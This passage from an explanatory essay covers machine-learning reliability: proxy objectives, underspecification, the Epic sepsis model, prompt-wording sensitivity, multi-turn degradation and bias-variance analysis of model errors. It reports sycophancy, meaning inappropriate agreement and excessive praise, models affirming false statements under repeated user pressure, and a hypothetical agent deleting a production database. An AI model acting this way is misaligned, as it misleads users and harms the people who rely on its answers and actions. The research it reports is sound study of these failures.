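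OpenAI wrote that memory also sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The profile doesn't change the model's parameters, so retraining on better ratings may not remove this effect.

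### Health cost in place of health need

Proxy objectives also caused problems in systems that predate today's chatbots. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm used predicted treatment cost as a proxy for need.

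The US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. So although cost seems a reasonable proxy for illness, since sick people generally need more treatment, Black patients tended to get lower scores than equally ill white patients. At the programme's cutoff score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this would have risen to 46.5% if the programme had treated equally sick patients equally.

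The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing it on its stated objective would not have revealed the problem. To find it, the researchers had to compare the scores with a separate measure of health. When they worked with the manufacturer to change the algorithm's target from cost to a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

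In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), Suresh and Guttag call this a measurement problem and list it as one of seven sources of harm. Training data can also record past injustice accurately or leave out part of the population. Developers can fit one model to groups that need different ones, make modelling choices that worsen results for some groups, or test on unrepresentative data. Finally, people can use the finished system for something it doesn't suit.

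The list is useful for checking where a project could go wrong, but the spam filter with two equally good clues doesn't fit it neatly. Even with correct labels and a sensible objective, the developer could still get the wrong filter by chance.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this kind of chance in real systems. They trained the same image-recognition model 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, which controls random choices in training such as the parameters' starting values.

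They then ran an ordinary test on photographs that resembled the training data. They also ran stress tests, which check how a model behaves under conditions that ordinary testing leaves out, such as heavily pixelated pictures or objects in unusual positions.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
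| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models performed about equally well on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones a model one standard deviation above the average got 22.1% right and a model one standard deviation below got 17.3%. Scores on ordinary photographs correlated at most weakly with scores on pixelated ones, so they gave a developer little help in choosing the model that handled pixelation better.

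Models can also differ in their answers when their accuracy is nearly the same. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the accuracies of the 50 models had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, but pairs of models disagreed on an average of 50.9% of the pictures. On ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 24.5%.

The effect also occurs with pictures that have not been deliberately damaged. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. A clinic that bought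 a camera of the new type could not tell from the standard test which version it had.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can help a developer tell underspecification from other faults. If the fault comes from underspecification, some of the retrained models may behave well. D'Amour and colleagues cite a different kind of fault, in a skin cancer diagnosis system that relied on the ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. In the training photographs, the ink was a very good clue that a doctor suspected cancer. A model that ignored it would get a lower score, so retraining with another seed should produce the same fault.

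Retraining does not always show why a model fails. If ten retrained models all fail in the same way, the data or the objective may be at fault, but the training method may also favour one of several equally good solutions. Retraining is also expensive. D'Amour and colleagues could train an image model 50 times, but few companies would do this with the largest language models. They could, however, repeat the shorter, later stages of training.

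### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Underspecification matters for decisions about individuals because equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants, and two models are each wrong about whether 10 of them would repay. The models agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same 10 people, but disagree on 20 people if their errors don't overlap. Two models with an error rate of $e$ can therefore disagree on between zero and $2e$ of yes-or-no cases. If the bank's models make independent errors, they disagree on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%, of applicants.

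The bank could switch between the models without changing its accuracy, but up to 20 applicants would get the opposite decision. One of the models is right about each of those applicants, but the bank can't tell which from the overall accuracy. A rejected applicant could reasonably object that the decision depended on an accident of training.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that predictive multiplicity is pervasive in medical AI. Small changes in training led to different predictions for individual patients, although the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

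The same thing happens with language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examined models trained further for standard language tests with different seeds, and found that both the overall scores and the answers to individual questions varied significantly. Its example is two models that are both 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their predictions. For yes-or-no questions this is the lowest agreement possible, because it requires the models to be wrong on entirely different questions. The paper also cites a review of 85 papers on language processing, more than half of which used seeds in potentially risky ways. Twenty-four used a single fixed seed, so their results could not have revealed this variation.

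This variation is different from one model giving different answers on repeated runs. Either of the bank's models could give a rejected applicant the same answer every day. The arbitrary event happened once, during training, so greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic do not remove it. Users may encounter this variation when a company replaces a model with another that has the same test score.

Disagreement between models doesn't always change what happens to people. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research generally doesn't test whether the differences affect the final decision when a human makes it. A loan officer or doctor might overrule an odd score or trust whichever score they see.

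A second model can also help the bank find errors. If the two models make independent errors, they agree on 82 of 100 applicants and are right about 81 of those 82, or almost 99%. The bank could use the shared answer for those 82 and have a person examine the other 18, which would take some staff time but catch most of the errors. It would catch none if both models made the same mistakes.

### The Epic sepsis model

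Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) says that Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. Wong and other researchers tested the model at the University of Michigan in 2021 and got 0.63.

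The Michigan test covered 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 6.6% of them. At the alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. In 1,000 stays, it would flag about 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis and miss the other 44. It would also flag about 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis, so only about 12% of the flagged patients would have it.

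Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues combined three independent studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worst at the two hospitals with the highest rates of sepsis, about 12%.

Distribution shift is a natural explanation. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the original model's weights were fixed, so every hospital used the same formula regardless of its patients. The nine-hospital comparison is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because the same model performed very differently across hospitals in one network.

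Shift doesn't account for the whole gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list other likely causes. One is that the comparison used nonclinical labels for sepsis, which makes the gap partly a proxy problem. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe them because they suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for detecting what staff already knew, as with the skin-cancer system that relied on doctors' ink.

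In 2022, Epic released a second version with a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can adjust it using records of their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis patients in the analysis.

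| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score for flagging 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one scored higher at every site. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't show that local adjustment was responsible, because Epic changed the model and the definition at the same time and none of the four systems tried the new version unadjusted.

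Hospitals running the same product still need very different thresholds. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of its sepsis patients, and Emory needs 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients.

The results are less impressive in the last column of the table. The new version doesn't give reliable scores in the first hour to patients without a blood count, so the researchers excluded those who developed sepsis in that time. If they count as missed, the share of sepsis patients flagged at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. At Emory it falls to 54%.

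The AUROC also depends on what the model has to predict. The figures in the table cover a whole hospital visit. When Wong and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. For sepsis within 12 hours, a hospital would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. So many false alerts may lead staff to ignore correct ones.

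### Whether more data and larger models help

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models and more data will not remove the problems caused by proxy objectives. With more records, the health-cost algorithm would have predicted cost more accurately but still underestimated the needs of Black patients. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger language models repeated users' views more often than smaller ones did. GPT-5.4 also gave excessive praise, although it is far larger than the models Yang and colleagues tested.

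A better model could still help if developers use it to build a better proxy, for instance by having it judge answers instead of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the judge needs instructions, and these can go wrong in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause this, so the effect of typical instructions could be smaller.

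There is a better case for optimism about underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. Its average accuracy on pixelated pictures was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller model, and the standard deviation in accuracy between versions was 0.8 percentage points rather than 2.4. Pairs of versions disagreed on 25.3% of the pictures of objects in unusual settings, half as often as pairs of versions of the smaller model.

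Yet on low-contrast pictures, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points to 1.9. The comparison may also make the larger model look more consistent than it is, because all its versions began from the same pretrained copy and differed only in the final stage of training. These results date from 2020, so they don't show how much variation remains in today's models, but they suggest that scale reduces the problem without removing it.

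The content of the extra data matters more than the amount. A million more emails in which all the spam has both clues would not help the developer tell the two spam filters apart, but a hundred genuine invoices could be enough. A very large dataset is more likely to include such examples by chance, which may be one reason scale helps.

More data help most with distribution shift when they come from the place where people will use the system. The larger image model got 52.0% of the pictures of objects in unusual settings right, compared with 25.9% for the smaller model, so broader training can also prepare a system for conditions its developers didn't plan for. But conditions keep changing, and a hospital that adjusts its sepsis model to last year's patients may need to adjust it again after opening a new cancer ward.

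The improvements also help only at organisations that install them. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version of the sepsis model came out, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations were using that version and more than 100 were still using the original.

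## How wording, context and missing information change the result

A distribution shift can be as small as one user's way of asking a question. Someone asking a chatbot how much paint to buy for a bedroom might phrase the question differently from anything in the developers' tests, ask it after a long conversation in which they have said several wrong things about paint, or forget to mention the ceiling height.

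Neither the wording nor the old mistakes should affect the answer. But without the ceiling height, the question has no single right answer. Two runs based on different assumed heights will give different amounts of paint, even if the arithmetic in both is correct.

### The same request in other words

The first systematic tests of wording varied layout and punctuation. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues wrote rules that generate different prompt formats with the same meaning. One format might put "Passage:" before a text and "Answer:" before the reply, while another puts the same labels in capitals or on separate lines. For each of 53 classification tasks, they picked ten formats at random and measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

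The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions also had large spreads. The best format for one model often wasn't the best for another, so the choice of format could decide which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points, changing the format made the other model win by at least two points 14% of the time.

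These models are now old, and the way researchers graded them may have exaggerated the effect. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of reading what it writes. Sclar and colleagues did this for their main results. But a model that was about to write a full sentence may give every bare option a low probability, and the order of those probabilities may mean little. Other tests search the output for a fixed phrase and can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym.

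Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, tested this objection on seven models, the newest from April 2025. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions for each of six tests. Where they could, they graded the answers both by the usual rigid methods and with a language model that was given the correct answer and judged whether the tested model's answer meant the same thing.

Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% on one multiple-choice test under rigid grading, depending on the wording. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge graded the answers. On a mathematics test, where the rigid method could recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little under either kind of grading. The objection therefore holds for much of the sensitivity that earlier tests measured.

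A judge's verdicts may also depend on wording, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how much. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two models chose the better of two responses under two equivalent sets of judging instructions. One model's usual preference was the same under both sets on eight of ten questions, and the other's on seven. Ten questions are very few, though, and comparing two responses is harder than checking one against a known answer. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same results with a different judge, and human graders mostly agreed with the original judge.

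People checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 wordings, and on 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some wordings and wrong with others. The average scores don't show these changes. Gemma-2's accuracy on the multiple-choice test stayed close to 90% because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, yet 7 of the 50 questions in the human-graded sample changed between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, so sampling didn't cause these changes, though rounding on the servers may have caused a few.

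Hua and colleagues found that 73% of questions gave the same result under all 12 wordings, and they present this as evidence that wording has little effect. That is reasonable for someone comparing models, who only needs stable averages. A user with a single question has more reason to care about the other 27%. But that figure includes every question where even one of the 12 wordings gave a different result, so any two wordings would disagree on fewer questions.

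### When the details arrive one at a time

People often begin with a vague request and add details as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the result. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces, called shards, that together contain the same information.

One of the instructions is a school maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready. Later messages give his speed, his target and the melting rate, one at a time. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will probably give three hours as the answer.

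Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces but could reveal at most one per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. The researchers did not warn the tested models that details would be missing. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. The results for GPT-4.1 are typical.

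| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers. Captions and summaries earn partial credit, so their lower scores don't mean most of them were useless.

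When Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces and gave them one at a time, every model did worse on every task. The average loss was 39% of the original score. Putting all the pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the new wording alone can't explain the larger loss. The researchers had already discarded instructions whose reworded versions scored less than 80% of the original in a trial, so the 5% isn't a general estimate of sensitivity to wording.

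### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's average can fall because it can no longer do certain tasks at all, or because it now does them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues defined two measures from the set of scores $S$ that a model gets over repeated runs of one instruction:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

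Aptitude, $A$, is roughly the score in a good run. Unreliability, $U$, is the gap in score between a good run and a bad one. The researchers calculate both for each instruction and then average each over all instructions. They illustrate the measures with ten imaginary instructions, each run ten times.

| What happens | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine instructions always succeed and one always fails | 90 | 90 | 0 |
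| Six always succeed and four always fail | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine succeed in six or seven runs out of ten and one always fails | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The last two rows have the same average, but a user who tries again would gain nothing in one case and would often succeed in the other.

The real results were closer to the last row. When models received the instructions one piece at a time, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good and a bad run of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. More capable models were also more reliable when given complete instructions, but this advantage largely disappeared in the longer conversations.

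The measures are rather coarse for tasks that a model gets either right or wrong. With ten runs, any instruction that succeeds between two and eight times has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's chance of success falls from 100% to 70%, its measured aptitude will usually stay the same, and the whole decline will appear as unreliability. The finding that models kept most of their aptitude therefore means only that they could still succeed sometimes.

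The pattern may also depend on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applied the same measures to ten models that answered questions using retrieved documents. Unreliability rose for all ten, but only by 5.1 to 7.8 points. When the models had no documents, scores on good and bad runs fell together.

### Early answers and what follows from them

Laban and colleagues searched the conversations for causes. The most important seems to be that models answer too soon. In the Python and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and models may have waited longer on problems that were easier for other reasons, but the pattern held for most of the range in all 15 models.

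A model that answers early has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and it then tends to build on that answer instead of starting again. Correct Python programs from the split conversations were 27% longer than those from complete instructions, apparently because they still contained code left over from earlier attempts. Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, where each message added new documents, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary referred to documents from the eighth message and only 8% to those from the second or third.

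A translation test supports this explanation. The simulated user supplied a German text two sentences at a time, and neither of the two models tested got noticeably worse. They had little to revise, because a new sentence doesn't make the translation of the previous ones wrong in the way that the melting snowballs make the earlier answer wrong.

Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Reasoning models' responses were 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

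### What helped

Lowering the temperature greatly improved reliability only when the instruction was complete. On complete instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 at temperature zero. In the split conversations, it was still 29.7 with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at temperature zero. Rounding can change a single token in an early reply, which can alter every message after it.

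Repeating earlier details helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 in the split conversations. It averaged 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier details with each new one, and 76.6 when the user restated everything once at the end. The second method is hard to automate because it requires knowing in advance which message will be the last.

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same list of pieces with no conversation before it. It had the same information after the final restatement, so the difference of about 14 points must come mostly from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. This supports Laban and colleagues' advice that users ask the chatbot to collect all the requirements so far and then paste them into a new chat.

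Developers can also train models for such conversations. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a form of self-training that recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss on a mathematics task, although it worsened the smallest model's results on complete instructions. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) proposes rewarding a model for abstaining while information is missing. This removes the incentive to guess, which ordinary right-or-wrong grading creates.

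### Newer models and simulated users

The effect has shrunk in newer models but hasn't gone away. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python task. Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Found in Conversation* reports losses of at least 31% before retraining, and *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their scores.

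Most of this evidence depends on simulated users, and real users behave differently. Laban and colleagues argue that their simulation was too easy and that real conversations probably go worse, because their simulated user always supplied every necessary detail by the end and never misunderstood a term or gave up in frustration. The conference version of the study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), adds that they scored each conversation by the model's best answer, so the model had several attempts in a conversation but only one when it received a complete instruction.

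But the simulation was also harder than real life in some ways. If a model asked three questions at once, the simulated user could answer only one in the next message, whereas most people would answer all three. A person who saw the answer "three hours" might also object that it ignores the melting, which is a clearer correction than adding a new fact without commenting on the old answer. It's therefore uncertain whether 33% is too high or too low for ordinary use. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the researchers split an instruction into just two parts, so the effect doesn't depend on splitting it into many small ones.

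### The same question after a different conversation

Earlier messages in a chat can also change a model's answer to a question that is complete in itself. In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each one to seven models up to 50 times in one chat. Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 of them after 50 repetitions. In 34 of its 100 sequences, it went back and forth between rejecting and accepting the statement.

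Some of that back-and-forth may not be due to repetition, since GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself in the marketing study, where every prompt was identical. The drift from four accepted statements to 18 is better evidence that the conversation itself had an effect.

GPT-3.5 was by far the oldest model in the study and performed worst. Under repetition, it affirmed false statements in 12.3% of its answers, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the researchers repeated all 100 statements 50 times, those rates amount to 615 and four false answers out of 5,000. None of the seven models dates from 2026, so the study can't establish how today's models behave, but the results give little reason to expect that repetition would make them affirm an obvious falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. Repetition may have more effect on obscure facts, as Kelley's *Study*, the University of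 Arizona's account of the research, reports that all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics.

In ordinary use, people ask leading questions and argue for things they wrongly believe. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* gives the example of asking whether the film *Good Will Hunting* has a scene that refers to Adolf Hitler. ChatGPT will most likely answer correctly that it doesn't, but after a nudge from the user, many models agree that it does and describe the invented scene. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered only 27% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly under sustained misleading persuasion. It also found more sycophancy in newer open models, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to mislead.

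Starting a new chat helps here too. When Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues showed models their own false answers in new conversations, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them. Evidently, these models could recognise the mistakes, but the earlier conversation had made agreement more likely.

### Ambiguous requests and clarifying questions

If a chatbot recommends four litres of paint in one run and six in another, the user may have left out a detail, or the model may be unreliable. The user can check by adding the missing detail and asking several more times in new chats. If the answers now agree, the missing detail caused the variation. If they still differ, either the model is unreliable or the question has several equally good answers.

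By this standard, most of the failures that Laban and colleagues counted are the models' fault. "Three hours" is a sensible answer until the message about melting makes it wrong. The user was vague at first but eventually supplied everything a complete instruction would have contained.

A model can still handle an incomplete request well by asking a question, giving separate answers for different cases, or stating its assumption. If a chatbot writes "six litres, assuming a ceiling of 2.4 metres", the user can check that assumption. Models often do none of this. In four of Laban and colleagues' six tasks, they usually attempted a full answer in reply to the first message.

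A model should ask for clarification when a wrong guess would, on average, do more harm than the question. Suppose that answering a question takes the user one minute and fixing a wrong guess takes ten. If the model guesses right 70% of the time, fixing its mistakes takes an average of three minutes per request, so it should ask. If it guesses right 95% of the time, the average falls to half a minute, which is less than the time needed to answer. An agent about to delete a database should ask even when its guesses are nearly always right, because a wrong one would do so much damage.

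Clarifying questions work only if the model can tell that something is missing. If Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, the problem looks complete, so nobody would think to ask whether any melt. The user may also not know the answer, or may have no preference until they see a result they dislike. In these cases the model has to give a provisional answer and revise it properly when new information arrives.

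Asking a clarifying question also turns a single request into a conversation of at least two messages, and models start to become unreliable at that point. The question therefore helps most if the model, or the software around it, then combines the reply with the original request and works from the complete version, with no earlier attempt in the context.

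## Consistent and inconsistent error

Some of a chatbot's wrong answers change from run to run, while others are the same every time. Statisticians split error into variance, which comes from the part that changes, and squared bias, which comes from the part that repeats. Bias in this sense does not mean unfairness.

### Splitting the error of repeated guesses

Suppose two towns are 100 km apart by road, and a user asks two chatbots for the distance four times each.

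| | Guesses (km) | Average guess | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 104, 108, 112, 116 | 110 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Chatbot B | 90, 98, 104, 112 | 101 | 1 | 65 | 66 |

The bias is the average guess minus the true distance, so chatbot A's is 10 km. Each guess misses the truth by the bias plus its own distance from the average guess. Squaring that sum gives the squared bias, the squared distance from the average, and twice the product of the two. The product averages to zero because the guesses above and below the average cancel out, which leaves

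$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Variance makes up 17% of chatbot A's error and 98% of chatbot B's. These percentages show the kind of error each chatbot makes, not the amount. Chatbot B's total error is only about half as large as chatbot A's, so chatbot B is still the better source.

Averaging reduces only the variance. If the guesses are independent, the average of $E$ guesses has $1/E$ of the variance of a single guess. Averaging four guesses lowers the expected squared error from 66 to about 17 for chatbot B, but only from 120 to 105 for chatbot A.

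In the classical version of this split, researchers retrain a model many times and measure how much its predictions change. In the newer version, they compare repeated runs of one trained model, which can put the same mistake in a different category. If a bank's model rejects a good applicant every time it runs, but most retrained copies would accept them, the mistake is mainly variance in the classical version and all bias in the newer one.

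### From guesses to answers

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the newer version to language models. They define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that is variance:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}}$$

It is 0 when a model makes the same mistake in every run, and 1 when its errors have no consistent direction.

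The arithmetic is easiest for a test that a program either passes or fails. If the program passes in a share $p$ of its runs, the error is $1-p$. Its average result falls short of a pass by $1-p$, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. The rest of the error, $p(1-p)$, is variance. Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of $p$, the pass rate.

Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a set of tests by dividing the total variance by the total error. If the tests are pass-or-fail and have equal weight, this is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would pass if repeated. Suppose a program passes one test in nine of ten runs and fails another in all ten. Only one of its 11 failures is on the first test, so the error-incoherence is 1/11 × 0.9, or about 8%.

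### The hot mess study

The idea behind the study comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue its goals consistently. He pointed out that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet are often "a hot mess". In a small survey of 15 people, he had four list 60 machine-learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by how well each entry's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey shows how people see companies and animals, but it is weak evidence about how AI systems behave.

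Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replaced these impressions with measurements. In summer 2025 they tested reasoning models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Test | Task | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Distance from the right option |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems | Failed checks of the repaired program |
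| Safety questions | Questions about matters such as being shut down | Departure from the answer developers want |
| Synthetic optimiser | Imitating a program that looks for a minimum | Distance from the minimum |

The researchers collected at least 30 runs of each question or software problem. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran the model three times with each. The variance on these tests therefore includes the effects of context, sampling and rounding.

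### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the work on every task and for every model, whether they measured length in reasoning tokens, an agent's actions or an optimiser's steps. They call this their most robust finding.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the runs on each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. Splitting the runs on the software problems by number of actions gave similar results.

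Comparing runs on the same question rules out harder questions as the reason some runs are longer, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A run may become long because the model has already departed from its usual approach, and some questions may have wrong options that only a long argument can make plausible.

The study's results on reasoning budgets, settings that control how much a model reasons, also make it doubtful that long reasoning itself causes inconsistency. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, error-incoherence should have increased. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets give a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. An unusually long run therefore looks like a warning sign of inconsistency, but limiting a model's reasoning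 may not make it more consistent.

### Larger models

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error there. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 did not.

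In a more controlled experiment, they trained small models from scratch to imitate a hand-written program. The program starts somewhere on a smooth, bowl-shaped mathematical surface and repeatedly steps downhill by a fixed distance. The models, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned from 20,000 recorded walks to predict the program's next step. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers measured how far it finished from the bottom.

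Larger models finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The models used greedy decoding, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a wrong goal. This is a fair objection to the experiment, because a small model that gets stuck halfway down has a large error, but there is no reason to think it had a different goal.

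The critique also argues that the study's summary overemphasises the increases. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. The study's more cautious conclusion, that larger size alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence, is easier to defend.

### Averaging a model's answers

Hägele and colleagues tested whether averaging works on language models as well as on guesses about distance. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, and in each answer the model gave a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers and compared the group averages with one another. As the theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same.

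Averaging therefore makes a model's remaining errors more consistent. If a developer averages 32 answers and the result is still wrong, averaging another 32 will probably produce much the same mistake.

Averaging repeated outputs is difficult to apply to agents because many actions can't be undone. A developer can collect 32 answers to an exam question and discard the outliers, but if an agent deletes a production database in one run, the other 31 runs can't restore it. Developers can still average an agent's plans before it acts, or let it work on copies of the data.

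### Industrial accidents

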